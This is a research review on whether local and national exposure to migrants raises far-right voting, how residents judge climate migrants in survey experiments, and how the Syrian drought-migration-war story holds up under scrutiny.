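Hangartner, Dinas and colleagues surveyed 2,070 islanders for *Does Exposure to the Refugee Crisis Make Natives More Hostile?* (2019). They found that exposure to the refugee crisis caused lasting increases in hostility towards refugees, immigrants and Muslim minorities, and in support for restrictive asylum policies. Exposed islanders were also more willing to take political action for such policies.

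### Two findings from Austria

*Immigration and Voting for the Far Right* (Halla, Wagner and Zweimüller, 2017) examined the rise of Austria's Freedom Party (FPÖ) from less than 5% of the vote in the early 1980s to more than 20% in 2013. Immigrants tend to follow earlier immigrants, so the study used old settlement patterns to predict where newcomers would go. The FPÖ gained more where more immigrants settled, but immigration explained only about a tenth of the variation between communities. Each additional percentage point of foreign citizens raised the party's vote share by less than 0.2 percentage points.

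Steinmayr (2021), in *Contact versus Exposure*, studied Upper Austria, which held a state election in September 2015 while refugees were crossing it on their way to Germany. In the border municipalities they passed through, the far-right vote rose by about 1.5 points more than elsewhere. In municipalities that housed asylum seekers, it rose by less than elsewhere, and Steinmayr first estimated the difference at 4.4 points. Welcoming places might have volunteered to host, so he used the presence of guesthouses and other group accommodation, built earlier for other purposes, to predict which municipalities would host. However, villages with large guesthouses may depend on tourists and be used to strangers, which weakens this method.

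Both studies could be right. Halla and colleagues studied all immigrants over more than three decades, whereas Steinmayr studied asylum seekers who had arrived in the previous few months. Villagers may get used to one house of asylum seekers whom they know by name and still resent a steady change in the village's population.

### The pooled estimate

*Local Immigration and Support for Anti-Immigration Parties* (Cools, Finseraas and Rogeberg, 2021) combines 20 European studies designed to separate the effect of immigration from migrants' own choices about where to live. Most of the 31 main estimates taken from these studies give the change in the anti-immigration vote for each additional percentage point of immigrants in the local population, and they range from −0.04 to 2.36 points. A conventional analysis, which lets the true effect differ between places, gives an average of about 0.4.

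The precise studies had found small effects and the imprecise ones large effects, and none of the 31 estimates was significantly negative. This is the pattern to expect if researchers and journals tend to drop results that are insignificant or have the "wrong" sign. Cools and colleagues therefore modelled publication itself. They assumed that true effects vary around an average *μ* with a spread of *σ*, so that a study with standard error *se* produces an estimate

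$$\hat\theta_i \sim N\!\left(\mu, \sqrt{\sigma^2 + se_i^2}\right)$$

They then let the chance of publication depend on the type of result, *k*, which could be significantly positive, insignificant or significantly negative. The likelihood of seeing a given published estimate becomes

$$L_i = \frac{\tau_{k(i)} \, f(\hat\theta_i \mid se_i)}{\sum_k \tau_k \, P(k \mid se_i)}$$

Here *f* is the density of the normal distribution above, *P* is the probability that a study of that precision yields a result of type *k*, and *τ* is the chance of publishing that type relative to a significantly positive one. Under this model, a low *τ* for insignificant results implies that many small effects went unpublished.

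With this correction, the average effect is close to zero, and the upper end of its 95% interval is about 0.3. In a test on simulated data with publication bias, the ordinary model's 95% interval missed the true value 39% of the time, compared with 6% for the corrected model. Cools and colleagues also considered an explanation other than publication bias, that researchers gather more data when they expect a small effect, but this would require researchers to predict their results almost perfectly.

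The pool also seems to mix units. It includes the Greek islands with an effect of 0.60, but Dinas and colleagues report that figure for one additional refugee *per resident*, while the other studies' effects are for one per hundred residents. In those units, the Greek effect would be about 0.006. Correcting it would lower the conventional average and so support the conclusion that the typical local effect is small.

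The average effect is near zero, but the corrected model implies that half of all true effects lie between −0.3 and 0.35, and 95% between −1.1 and 1. Denmark's 1.34 would be an unusually strong reaction, so it is a poor guide to other countries.

### Passing through, living nearby and waiting

The Greek and Austrian results suggest that brief contact with people passing through increases hostility and that lasting contact reduces it. The psychologist Gordon Allport argued in 1954 that prejudice falls when groups meet on equal terms, work towards shared goals and have the support of the authorities. None of these conditions can be met when people spend only two days on a quayside.

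The evidence on brief exposure to refugees is fairly consistent. Gessler, Tóth and Wachs (2021) found in *No Country for Asylum Seekers?* that Hungarian settlements through which refugees travelled in 2015 voted more heavily against refugees in a national referendum the following year. The effect weakened sharply with distance. In later elections, the far-right opposition gained votes in these settlements and the governing party lost them, even though the government had closed the border.

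Studies of lasting contact disagree about its effect on far-right voting. According to the Joint Data Center's *Local exposure to refugees changed attitudes to ethnic minorities in the Netherlands*, Dutch people whose neighbourhoods received refugees became 4.6 points less likely to vote for the far right than people whose neighbourhoods did not. But Adema reports that Bose, Marie and Stans (2025) found an increase in far-right support when they compared Dutch polling stations. Both studies found that support for the far right fell the longer residents lived near a centre, and neither found an effect on whole municipalities.

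*Limited backlash?* (Ferwerda and Riaz, 2025) studies refugee housing in Berlin. The city placed this housing mostly in neighbourhoods with many foreigners and young people, so simply comparing neighbourhoods would be misleading. Because the city also redraws many voting precincts before every election, the study merges precincts into 341 stable units and compares how the vote in each changed between 2013 and 2017. Where refugee housing opened within 150 metres of a unit's centre of population, the vote share of the far-right Alternative for Germany (AfD) rose by 2.6 percentage points more than elsewhere (95% interval 0.05 to 5.1). At 250 metres there was no detectable effect. The interval for the 150-metre result only just excludes zero, but the result is a reason to doubt that living near refugees reliably makes voters less hostile to them.

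Voters can also react before asylum seekers arrive. In October 2023 the lower house of the Dutch parliament passed the Dispersal Act, which obliges municipalities to house asylum seekers. Only 119 of 342 municipalities were doing so, all voluntarily. An election followed six weeks later. Adema estimates that by 2025 the far-right vote had risen by 0.6 percentage points more in municipalities that now expected to host than in those that already did. Among newly obliged municipalities, each percentage point of expected asylum seekers added about 1.2 points to the far-right vote. In the 44 municipalities that had opened a centre by 2025, support for the far right had not fallen relative to those still waiting. Some of these voters may have objected to the minister's power to overrule their council rather than to asylum seekers themselves.

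Arrivals can even reduce the far-right vote. *Migration Shocks and Voting* (FREE Policy Briefs, 2026) reports that Polish areas with more Ukrainian workers after 2014 or more Ukrainian refugees after 2022 voted less for the far right. The effect appeared only after Ukrainians became prominent in public debate and the far-right party Konfederacja turned against them. It was about ten times stronger in areas with many refugees than in areas with many workers. Yet Konfederacja's candidate won almost 15% of the vote in the first round of the 2025 presidential election, about double the party's share in 2023.

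### The swing that reaches every district

Upper Austria had a similar contrast. The FPÖ's vote share there rose from about 15% to about 30% in 2015, so municipalities that hosted asylum seekers also moved towards the far right, but less than the others. A comparison between municipalities measures only this difference, not the overall rise.

The vote for the far right in place *i* at election *t* can be written as

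$$V_{it} = \beta R_{it} + \gamma N_t + \mu_i + \lambda_t + \varepsilon_{it}$$

*R* is the number of migrants in that place and *N* is the number in the whole country. *γ* is the effect on every voter of learning from television, social media or politicians that migrants have come. As in the studies of weather and migration, *μ* covers lasting local features and *λ* covers other shared shocks. *N* and *λ* are the same everywhere in a given year, so comparing places cannot separate their effects. The natural experiments estimate *β*, but the argument about instability depends mainly on *γ*.

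In Germany, the far-right vote rose by much more than the local effects would predict. The country took in about 1.2 million asylum seekers in 2015 and 2016, around 1.4% of its population. At 0.4 points for each percentage point of population, the local effect would have added about 0.6 points to the far-right vote, and at the Danish rate about 1.9. The AfD's share rose by almost eight points, from 4.7% in 2013 to 12.6% in 2017. Ferwerda and Riaz attribute most of the party's gains in Berlin to concern about the country as a whole, since few voters lived next to refugee housing.

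The timing of changes in public opinion supports a large national effect. The AfD polled at around 4% in the summer of 2015, after a split in its leadership, and passed 10% early in 2016. In German surveys, concern about immigration rose by 21 percentage points nationally after the arrivals, but was almost three points lower in districts that received many refugees than in those that received few. In Hungary, the share of people who named immigration as one of the country's most important problems rose from nearly zero in mid-2013 to over 30% in November 2015, and it stayed high after the refugees had gone.

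None of this isolates *γ*, because other things changed in the same years. Adema lists cuts to public services, economic shocks and population decline among the known causes of far-right voting. Immigration Policy Lab's *Migration is Driving Support For the Radical Right* (2024), which summarises research on Sweden and elsewhere in Europe, suggests that people leaving a region may matter more than immigrants arriving. If so, climate migration could radicalise voters in the places that people leave.

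Politicians also affect how much arrivals worry the public. The Hungarian government ran a long campaign against migration when few migrants remained in the country. The arrivals of 2015 probably caused a large part of the far right's gains in Germany and Austria, but the evidence for this rests on timing and plausibility and is much weaker than the evidence for the small local effects.

### What governments did after 2015

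Governments changed policy quickly, including those that did not include the far right. Hungary fenced its border with Serbia in September 2015 and sealed its border with Croatia on 17 October. Germany reintroduced checks on its Austrian border, and Sweden soon introduced its own. In early 2016 Austria and the Balkan states closed the overland route from Greece to central Europe.

On 18 March 2016 the EU and Turkey agreed that Turkey would take back people who crossed irregularly to the Greek islands, and that for every Syrian returned, the EU would admit another directly from Turkey. The EU also promised up to €6 billion for refugees in Turkey. Sea arrivals in Greece fell from about 857,000 in 2015 to 173,000 in 2016 and 30,000 in 2017. Some of the fall came from the closure of the Balkan route a few days before the agreement, after which people who reached Greece could no longer expect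 to travel on to Germany.

In 2015, EU governments agreed to relocate up to 160,000 asylum seekers from Italy and Greece to other member states, but they relocated only about 35,000. Hungary, Poland and the Czech Republic refused to take part, and the EU's highest court ruled in 2020 that they had broken the law.

Relying on neighbours to control migration also let those neighbours use migrants to apply pressure. In early 2020 Turkey encouraged migrants to cross into Greece, which responded by suspending asylum applications for a month. In 2021 Belarus, an ally of Russia, flew in people from the Middle East and steered them towards Poland, Lithuania and Latvia. Poland sent thousands of soldiers to its border with Belarus, and in 2025 it suspended the right to claim asylum there. The numbers of migrants were small, but their arrival led two democracies to suspend a legal right and brought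 troops from a NATO country face to face with those of a Russian ally.

The EU's Pact on Migration and Asylum, adopted in 2024, has applied since 12 June 2026. It requires governments to screen people who arrive irregularly and to decide some asylum claims quickly at the border, mainly those from nationalities that rarely qualify. Countries under pressure can draw on a "Solidarity Pool", and the others contribute by taking in asylum seekers, paying money or sending other help. The EPP Group, the main centre-right group in the European Parliament, announced the Pact in *Stronger borders, faster decisions, taking back control*, so the far right is no longer alone in promising to restore control.

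Implementation has been slow. The pool for 2026 was set at the equivalent of 21,000 relocations, but Euronews reports that only 1,283 will take place (*EU to relocate just 1,283 asylum seekers in 2026*, 2026). The Commission proposed a second pool on 6 November (European Commission, *Commission launches second Annual Migration Management Cycle*, 2026). Spain, Italy, Greece and Cyprus have been classed as under migratory pressure and are due to benefit from the second pool in 2027 (Euronews, *EU labels Spain, Italy, Greece and Cyprus 'under migratory pressure'*, 2026).

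Restrictive policy has reduced arrivals without reducing support for the far right. The AfD won almost 21% in Germany's 2025 election, well above its result in 2017. Political scientists disagree about whether mainstream parties win back voters by copying anti-immigration policies. In the Netherlands, the centre-right VVD first backed the Dispersal Act, then voted against it in parliament, and lost heavily in the municipalities the Act affected.

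### From anti-immigration votes to weaker institutions

Nobody has found a natural experiment for the last step, because countries do not get anti-immigration governments at random. Adema cites research, some of it on local governments, linking far-right leaders to weaker economies, poorer bureaucracies and more hate crimes. Those are real harms, but the evidence on whether such governments undermine independent courts, a free press or fair elections comes from a handful of national histories.

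Hungary, the usual example of migration weakening democracy, fits poorly because much of the weakening came before large numbers of refugees arrived in 2015. Viktor Orbán's Fidesz party won two-thirds of the seats in parliament in 2010, on about 53% of the vote. By 2012 it had passed a new constitution, a media law and a new electoral system, and had forced many senior judges into early retirement. Migration may have helped Fidesz to keep power, since it dominated the party's winning campaign in 2018. The government then made it a crime to help some asylum seekers with their claims, so migration politics did directly narrow civil liberties.

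Poland's Law and Justice party won power in October 2015 after campaigning against refugee quotas, and within months it was in conflict with the country's constitutional court. The party had already led the polls before the refugees arrived in Europe that summer. Few of them ever reached Poland, so any effect on the vote must have come from fear of migrants who were elsewhere. The party lost its majority in the 2023 election and left office.

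In other countries, democratic institutions withstood the rise of far-right and anti-immigration parties. Danish governments relied on the Danish People's Party for most of the period from 2001 to 2019 and passed some of Europe's strictest immigration laws, yet Denmark remains one of the world's most robust democracies. In Greece, Golden Dawn lost all its seats in the national parliament in 2019, and a court ruled in 2020 that it was a criminal organisation. The Dutch far-right Freedom Party (PVV) joined a coalition in July 2024, failed to repeal the Dispersal Act, which spreads asylum seekers across municipalities, and left the coalition the following June. Proportional representation helped limit the PVV's power, because a party with a quarter of the votes needs coalition partners, who can refuse to support its policies.

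Other electoral systems offer less protection. In 2016 Donald Trump, who put immigration at the centre of his campaign, won the US presidency by fewer than 80,000 votes across three states. Even a half-point effect could decide an election that close. During his second term, his administration clashed repeatedly with federal courts over deportations. But immigration was one of several issues in the elections he won, and many factors can each be decisive when a result is close.

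There is good evidence that sudden, disorderly arrivals shift some votes and that governments respond by restricting asylum. The claim that migration produced the far right's national gains requires more inference. The hypothesis that migration produced democratic decline fits parts of the Hungarian, Polish and American records, but several countries with similar election results did not have a similar decline.

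### Applying the results to climate migrants

Missirian and Schlenker's projections of asylum applications allow a rough calculation for Europe. The table is based on their figures for the end of the century and on the assumptions that the extra applications continue for ten years, every applicant stays, and the EU has 450 million people.

| Extra applications a year | Share of EU population after ten years | Rise in far-right vote at 0.4 points per percentage point | Rise at the Danish rate of 1.34 |
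|---|---|---|---|
| 98,000 (moderate emissions) | 0.2% | 0.1 points | 0.3 points |
| 660,000 (very high emissions) | 1.5% | 0.6 points | 2.0 points |

If the average is corrected for publication bias, the rise would be about zero. These numbers are small, but they include only the local effect. If the national reaction is as strong as events in Germany suggest, one summer of chaotic arrivals could matter more than a decade of steady ones.

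The calculation also assumes that voters would respond to climate migrants as they did to the people in these studies. The refugees in Denmark, on the Aegean islands and in Berlin had mostly fled war or persecution, and only some of the other studies covered immigrants in general. Voters might feel less obligation towards people who left a failing farm. Survey experiments can test this directly. Most climate migrants will also stay in their own countries, where, as citizens, they can vote and border policy cannot keep them out.

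## Survey experiments and aid trials on how residents treat newcomers

Survey experiments, in which respondents judge invented migrants, can show whether residents treat people who leave because of drought or floods differently from refugees and people looking for work.

The usual design is a conjoint experiment. Each respondent sees two migrants side by side, described by attributes such as age, job, religion and reason for moving, and chooses which of them should be allowed to settle. A computer picks the attributes at random. Profiles that mention a flood are therefore no younger or better educated, on average, than profiles that mention a search for work, and respondents' choices show how much the reason itself matters:

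$$\hat\delta_{\text{flood}} = \bar Y_{\text{flood}} - \bar Y_{\text{work}}$$

Here $\bar Y$ is the share of profiles with a given reason that respondents chose. If they chose 54% of the people fleeing floods and 49% of those seeking work, the estimated effect of fleeing floods rather than seeking work is five percentage points. Because the profiles differ in several attributes at once, respondents can reject Muslims, for example, without openly admitting it.

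However, a forced choice between two people shows only which one respondents prefer. They have to pick one person from every pair, so the average selection rate is 50% whether they would admit both people or neither.

### Climate migrants, economic migrants and refugees

Arias and Blair (2019), in *Changing Tides*, showed each of their American and German respondents nine pairs of migrants. Helbling (2020), in *Attitudes towards climate change migrants*, had each German respondent read about one 29-year-old man without a family and say whether Germany should let him in. In 2018 and 2019, other researchers interviewed city residents in Kenya and Vietnam about people applying to settle in their city from elsewhere in the country, a move closer to the one a typical climate migrant makes.

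In *Perceived deservingness shapes attitudes toward environmental migrants in rural Bangladesh*, Rudolph, Hormuth and colleagues (2026) applied the method in villages along the Jamuna River, where riverbank erosion displaces an estimated 200,000 people a year. They used pictures because many villagers could not read.

The table gives the difference in how often respondents accepted climate migrants, in percentage points.

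| Where | Respondents | Compared with economic migrants | Compared with people fleeing persecution |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States (Arias and Blair) | 1,176 | +4 to +5 | Lower |
| Germany (Arias and Blair) | 1,074 | +6 to +8 | Lower |
| Germany (Helbling) | 1,102 | +12 to +15 | −6 to −3 |
| Cities in Vietnam | 1,200 | −1 to 0 | +15 to +16 |
| Cities in Kenya | 1,200 | −2 | +5 |
| Villages in Bangladesh (Rudolph and colleagues) | 156 | +21 | – |

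Residents of rich countries rank climate migrants between economic migrants and refugees. *Changing Tides* (2022), the journal version of Arias and Blair's work, reports this ranking for migrants both from abroad and from within the country. Conjoint experiments in Denmark (*Attitudes to Climate Migrants*) and the Netherlands (*Is climate change a valid reason for migration?* (2025)) found the same ranking. Ideology helped explain how people judged climate migrants in Denmark, but the Dutch experiment did not find the expected effect of ideology.

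Helbling concluded that Germans support climate migrants about as much as political refugees, but his sample was too small to establish this. Only 168 people read about the man fleeing drought and 175 about the man fleeing persecution, and the six-point gap in support between the two groups has a margin of error of about ten points. Arias and Blair collected many more judgements and did find a gap.

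Helbling's respondents also read that the man's entire home country was becoming uninhabitable. That might be true of an atoll, but few people who leave a drought-stricken region could say it of their country. A farmer who leaves to look for work after three bad harvests would probably seem more like Helbling's economic migrant, whom 48% of respondents would admit, than his drought migrant, whom 60% would. Survey respondents are told why someone moved, but real migrants have mixed reasons, and politicians argue over which label to use.

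A migrant's reason for moving also affects residents' attitudes less than some other attributes do. *A Meta-Analysis of Attitudes Towards Migrants and Displaced Persons* (Weber, Stoop and colleagues, 2025) pooled 118 experiments with 428,881 respondents in 53 countries. Respondents' attitudes were 0.16 to 0.20 standard deviations more favourable towards people forced to move than towards economic migrants. Migrants with a professional job scored about 0.35 higher than unemployed migrants, and fluent speakers of the local language scored at least 0.30 higher than people who spoke none of it. Christians scored about 0.14 higher than Muslims. Climate migrants again came between refugees and economic migrants, but Weber and colleagues call this result tentative.

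So a climate migrant who is poor, has little schooling and does not speak the language could easily lose more sympathy for those reasons than they gain for fleeing a drought. The loss may be smaller than it seems, since respondents cared less about jobs and education when they judged people who had been forced to move.

### Attitudes where most climate migrants go

Only 24 of the 118 experiments took place in developing countries. Colombia, Syria, the Democratic Republic of Congo and Sudan together host around 19 million displaced people but supplied less than 2% of the respondents. Weber and colleagues found that the limited evidence from developing countries suggests a different ranking, in which residents prefer economic migrants to people who were forced to move.

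The Kenyan and Vietnamese city residents fit this pattern. They accepted climate migrants about as readily as people seeking work, and it made no difference whether the migrants had left because of a sudden storm or a long drought. In both countries, people fleeing persecution were the least welcome. Kenyans may associate them with refugees from Somalia and South Sudan, whom some see as a security threat. Vietnamese media rarely report persecution, so respondents there may have found it an implausible reason to move. In Vietnam, being able to support oneself raised acceptance by 17 points and having a university degree raised it by 14. In Kenya, being over 70 lowered acceptance by 28 points.

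Nairobi residents therefore show people who move there because of drought neither extra sympathy nor extra hostility. Respondents rated about two-thirds of the invented migrants at or above the midpoint of a seven-point scale, which suggests that many city residents accept migration from the countryside as normal.

The Bangladeshi villagers, by contrast, strongly preferred migrants who had lost land to river erosion. They also cared less about these migrants' religion, job and distance from home than they did for economic migrants. More than half of the villagers had lost a home to erosion. This group seemed to favour erosion migrants more than the others did, by about 13 points, but the sample was small and the difference could easily be due to chance (*p* = 0.12). If shared experience explains the welcome, sympathy should be strongest in places that face the same hazards as the migrants'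 homes. Those places are also likely to be poor and short of land, so sympathy may weaken if the hazards worsen.

### From stated attitudes to behaviour

Stated preferences can predict some real decisions. According to *International climate adaptation assistance*, a Swiss study from 2025, conjoint experiments have closely reproduced the results of popular votes. The best-known test used Swiss towns that had decided citizenship applications by secret ballot. Voters there received leaflets describing each applicant, so their task was nearly the same as that of survey respondents. A general election is much less like a survey, because voters choose between parties with positions on many issues and may never have met a migrant.

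Violence is even further from what these experiments measure. In Kenya, a profile's ethnic group changed its chance of acceptance by no more than four percentage points, yet violence, much of it along ethnic lines, killed more than a thousand Kenyans after the disputed election of 2007. All the interviewers were Kikuyu, which may have discouraged respondents from voicing some ethnic preferences. Even honest answers would describe average residents on an ordinary day, whereas a few hundred people are enough for a riot, usually once a politician or rumour has set them off.

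The experiments also provide little evidence on how the number of migrants affects attitudes. A respondent who would admit one hypothetical teacher from Ethiopia might not accept a camp of 5,000 people beside the village, and Weber and colleagues left out experiments that varied the scale of migration. Helbling varied it in a second experiment about whether Germany should help climate migrants. Some respondents read that relatively few would reach countries like Germany because most would go to neighbouring countries, and others read that many would come because the neighbours had similar problems. Agreement was 0.11 points lower on a four-point scale among people told to expect many (standard error 0.05).

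Within this average, agreement fell by about 0.2 points among people who seldom recycled, cut back on driving or bought pesticide-free food, but did not fall among people who did these things more often. The first group may matter more to the argument about instability, because parties that oppose immigration probably draw more of their voters from it. The effect in this group is still small, but reading that many people will come is a much weaker experience than watching them arrive.

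### What aid does to hostility

Zhou and Shaver credited aid with keeping the peace in provinces that host refugees. A study of individual households in Lebanon tests this more directly. Lebanon was a hard case because it had 4.5 million people and took in more than a million Syrians after 2011, most of whom rented homes in Lebanese towns instead of living in camps.

Aid could plausibly make residents more hostile or less. Poor Lebanese families might resent refugees receiving money when they got none, but refugees with money also buy food, pay rent and depend less on their neighbours. In *Does Aid Reduce Anti-refugee Violence?*, Lehmann and Masterson (2020) studied a UNHCR programme that gave refugees cash to get through the winter of 2013–14. The programme paid households living above 500 metres, where it is colder. Lehmann and Masterson surveyed 1,358 households living between 450 and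 550 metres. Families just above the line should resemble families just below it, apart from the money.

Cash aid to refugees in Lebanon did not increase violence against them and may have reduced it. Lehmann and Masterson found signs that recipients spent more in local shops, shared aid with Lebanese neighbours and could avoid people likely to attack them.

Like the European studies of voting, this comparison can detect only local effects, so it would miss any anger across Lebanon about foreigners getting free cash. The programme also ran for only one winter, early in a stay that has now lasted more than a decade for many refugees.

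Sharing aid with residents might reduce this wider resentment. Uganda's government expects roughly 30% of the aid for refugees to benefit the communities that host them. In Kampala, the economist Travis Baseler and colleagues gave cash grants to small business owners and explained that the money was a share of the aid for refugees. Recipients became more supportive of hosting refugees. These results suggest that some hostility comes from a belief that newcomers take more than they bring, and that a government with money to spend can change that belief.

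### What contact does

There is less evidence on contact with migrants. Rudolph and colleagues found no link between Bangladeshi villagers' attitudes and rough measures of their exposure to migrants. Nearly every village in the area had received migrants, so there was almost no comparison group without contact.

In a randomised trial in northern Iraq, published in 2020, the political scientist Salma Mousa assigned Christians displaced by Islamic State to amateur football teams that were either all Christian or included some Muslims. Players with Muslim teammates were more likely than those on all-Christian teams to be training with Muslims months later. They were no more likely to visit a restaurant in mostly Muslim Mosul, and their friendlier behaviour did not extend much beyond the people they had come to know.

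If this holds elsewhere, contact can calm relations on a street or in a workplace without changing how residents see later arrivals. Such contact also takes months of organised cooperation, which is hard to arrange during a sudden influx.

### Whether warnings make hostility worse

Some researchers think forecasts of mass climate migration are themselves harmful. In *Climate migration myths* (2019), a commentary signed by more than 25 researchers, Boas, Farbotko and colleagues objected that misleading claims about mass migration kept resurfacing in academic work and policy. In *New publication*, the geographer Mike Hulme, one of the signatories, quotes its conclusion that the politics of border security has "infiltrated science policy" and is biasing public and scientific debate. The commentary called for research on "climate mobilities", a term meant to cover the many ways people move, instead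 of research that starts by assuming a mass exodus.

The objection is that such forecasts make the public more hostile and help governments justify border controls. Experiments have tested only the effect on the public.

University of Michigan's *Information about climate-induced migration spurs negative attitudes about immigrants* describes work led by Ash Gillis. In a pilot survey of 350 Americans, people who knew that climate change could drive migration had more positive attitudes to immigrants. This may be because people who care about the climate also tend to welcome immigrants. In the main experiment, with more than 1,000 participants, reading about the link made attitudes more negative. According to Grist, an environmental news site, an article headlined "In U.S., Climate Change Driving Immigration Rise" provoked more hostility towards migrants than an article that reported a growing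 foreign-born population without explaining it. Both Republicans and Democrats reacted this way, but Democrats did so less strongly.

In *Effects of communicating the rise of climate migration on public perceptions*, the same team (Raimi, Sarge and colleagues, 2024) then gave different fictional news stories to 1,452 Americans in one experiment and 1,873 in another. According to the University of Michigan's *Communicating about climate change more effective when stories about those displaced hit* (2024), stories about foreigners moving to the United States made readers more worried about migration without increasing their support for climate policy, though they did increase support for helping people adapt where they live. Stories about Americans moving within the country caused less worry about migration and raised concern about climate change. Adding one migrant's personal story made little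 difference.

Arias and Blair found no such backlash when they gave Americans and Germans articles about climate change, migration or climate migration, and gave a control group an article about football. The articles had no meaningful effect on attitudes to climate migration or on support for climate policy. A review called *Communicating climate change and migration* reports inconsistent findings across this research. A backlash is therefore possible but unproven, and the clearest evidence for it comes from the United States, where immigration is an unusually partisan issue. Gillis and colleagues suggest that an initial defensive reaction could later give way to more sympathy, which an experiment that measures attitudes soon after reading would miss.

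The claim about borders is harder to test. Fear of climate migrants cannot explain much of Europe's border building since 2015, because governments were reacting mainly to people fleeing war and repression. But forecasts of climate migration may give governments another justification for policies they already want.

People who favour open discussion reply that the problem is how the subject is presented. The Migration Policy Institute, a think tank in Washington, argues that there is room for "pragmatic and bold narrative interventions" if communicators plan them carefully and practical help for migrants and hosts accompanies them. Some evidence from outside climate research supports this. In a 2025 British experiment, *An authoritarianism-compatible text changes British attitudes towards EU immigration*, a text of about 400 words written to appeal to people who value order, tradition and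 hard work made readers' views of EU immigration more positive. If nobody will forecast arrivals, cities cannot plan housing or water supplies for them, and politicians who want to exaggerate the numbers will do so anyway.

Carnegie Endowment (2026) warns that misinformed narratives about migration limit what policymakers can do, but its own introduction could misinform readers. It cites the World Bank's estimate that more than 200 million people could be forced to leave their homes by 2050. That figure is the extreme upper end of the Groundswell range and counts only people moving within their own countries.

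The dispute is easier to settle for forecasts than for warnings about instability. Most climate migrants will probably stay in their own country or region, and Helbling's respondents were somewhat more willing to help when they read that most would go to neighbouring countries, so an accurate forecast may also be one of the least frightening. A warning that migrants could bring down governments is alarming however carefully it is worded, and respondents' reactions to the news stories in these experiments are weak evidence of how the public would react to it.

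## Case histories of drought, flood and migration: Syria and Assam

For more than a decade, writers who warn that climate migrants could bring down governments have usually cited Syria as their example. A severe drought struck the country's northeast, farming families moved to the towns, an uprising began in 2011, and civil war drove millions of people abroad.

Process tracing, the detailed reconstruction of a single case, can test a story like this in ways that a regression cannot. It can show whether each step happened, whether the steps came in the right order, and whether the people in one step reappear in the next. If drought migrants helped to start the uprising, someone should have seen them at the protests or heard other protesters complain about them.

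Process tracing cannot show how often such a chain of events occurs. Researchers studied Syria because it had a war, as with many of the violent cases on Reuveny's list. If 200 droughts had sent farmers to the towns and one war had followed, the risk would be half a per cent, however well that war was documented. Abel and colleagues cite a 2018 paper which concluded that research on climate and conflict concentrates on a few cases, and that this may have biased its results. Before Syria, the favourite example was Darfur, in western Sudan. Ban Ki-moon blamed the war there partly on climate change in 2007, but critics later pointed out that no drought had directly preceded it.

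### Drought and harvests in northeast Syria

Kelley, Mohtadi and colleagues (2015) gave the best-known account of the Syrian case in *Climate change in the Fertile Crescent*. They argued that greenhouse gas emissions had made a drought this severe more than twice as likely, that the drought had displaced as many as 1.5 million people, and that the influx had worsened the unemployment, corruption and inequality behind the unrest. Selby, Dahi and colleagues (2017), in *Climate change and the Syrian civil war revisited*, checked the sources for each step of this argument and found none of the steps well supported.

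Nobody disputes that northeastern Syria was very dry. In the winter of 2007–08, Qamishli, on the Turkish border, received 25% of its usual rain, and Deir ez-Zor, on the Euphrates, received 12%. The winters before and after were dry but not exceptionally so, and by 2009–10 rainfall was close to normal. The drought therefore lasted three years, though many accounts say five or six. It also missed most of the country. Over those three years, Damascus, Aleppo and Homs had more rain than usual, and Dara'a, the southern town where mass protests began, had about its normal amount.

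The influence of climate change on the drought is less certain. Kelley and colleagues relied on a long-term drying trend across a region that covers parts of more than a dozen countries. Selby and colleagues found that only five of the 25 weather stations showed such a trend, and that it was weak or absent before the dry decade of 1999–2008. Kelley and colleagues replied that the recent drying was outside the range of natural variation. The political scientist Hendrix (2017) agreed with much of the critique but still found Kelley and colleagues' case for a climate signal convincing. In a 2016 study of tree rings, Benjamin Cook and colleagues found that 1998–2012 was probably the driest 15-year period in the Levant for 900 years, which gives the case some support. This dispute matters less for receiving areas than it seems to, because if a drought did set off the Syrian war through migration,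 future droughts could do the same, whatever caused this one.

Syria's harvest failed only once during the drought, in 2008. *Climate Change and the Syrian Civil War, Part II* (Selby, 2018) reports that wheat production fell that year by 47% nationally and by 59% in Hasakah, the north-eastern governorate that the drought hit hardest. Barley, which depends on rain, fell by 76% in Hasakah, and the number of sheep there dropped by 44%. Cotton, which farmers irrigate in summer, barely changed. In 2009 wheat and barley returned to near their long-term trend.

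Selby argues that drought cannot fully explain the wheat losses, because most of them were on irrigated fields. One of the other causes he suggests is the government's removal of fuel subsidies in May 2008, which raised fuel prices by 342% overnight and made pumping water far more expensive. But Syrian farmers harvest wheat in May and June, so the increase came too late to damage that year's crop much. It better explains why families gave up afterwards. The US embassy in Damascus blamed most of Hasakah's loss on a late frost and treated drought as one of several other causes.

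### How many people left, and why

The figure of 1.5 million displaced people came from one short humanitarian news report, which quoted a single Syrian official. Selby and colleagues suspect that he meant people *affected* by the drought, whom the UN put at 1.3 million. The UN and the government usually estimated that 40,000 to 60,000 families had been displaced, including 200,000 to 300,000 people from Hasakah. On these figures, people who left the northeast in 2008 and 2009 accounted for 4% to 12% of the growth of Syria's cities from 2003 to 2010, whereas Kelley and colleagues had implied about half. About 1.5 million refugees from Iraq added far more to that growth than the people who left the northeast.

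Selby and colleagues also point out that people were leaving long before the drought. About 135,000 Syrians a year moved from the countryside to cities between 2000 and 2005, and Hasakah was losing about 1.7% of its population a year in the late 1990s. This lowers the number of extra migrants, but perhaps not by much. At the old rate, Hasakah, with roughly 1.5 million people, would have lost about 50,000 in two years. Unless departures had sped up a great deal before the drought, most of the UN's estimated 200,000 to 300,000 migrants would still be extra, a small number for Syria as a whole but a very large one for Hasakah.

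It is harder to say how much of the migration the drought caused. Since the 1970s the state had promoted irrigated wheat and cotton, which made Syria a grain exporter but drained its groundwater. Under Bashar al-Assad, who became president in 2000, the state privatised its farms and withdrew support from farmers who had come to depend on it. It stopped subsidising fuel and then, in May 2009, fertiliser, and prices rose by 200–450%. A 2007 law let landowners end tenancies immediately, and a 2008 decree restricted land sales across Hasakah, where the government distrusted the large Kurdish population. Selby concludes that state policy had made the region vulnerable well before the rain failed. The researcher Francesca de Châtel, who interviewed migrants at the time, reports that for many farmers the loss of subsidies was a greater burden than the drought.

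Satellite images offer a check on these accounts. Angermayr, Anthony and colleagues (2023), in *The Syrian Climate-Migration-Conflict Nexus*, summarise 25 studies, including one in which Lina Eklund and five colleagues mapped Syrian cropland from 2000 to 2016. They found that by 2010 farmers had replanted nearly all the fields left fallow in the drought, which does not look like the agricultural collapse in the popular story. Eklund, Mohr and Dinc (2024), in *Cropland abandonment in the context of drought, economic restructuring, and migration*, found that abandonment in the northeast, defined as land left unused for three years or more, was already fairly high before 2008 and did not rise during the drought. von der Kammer, Dinc and Eklund (2025), in *The Drought-Migration-Conflict Nexus*, reached a similar conclusion. According to the press release from UNU-INWEH, the UN University institute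 that published their report, about 90% of cultivable land was in use in 2010.

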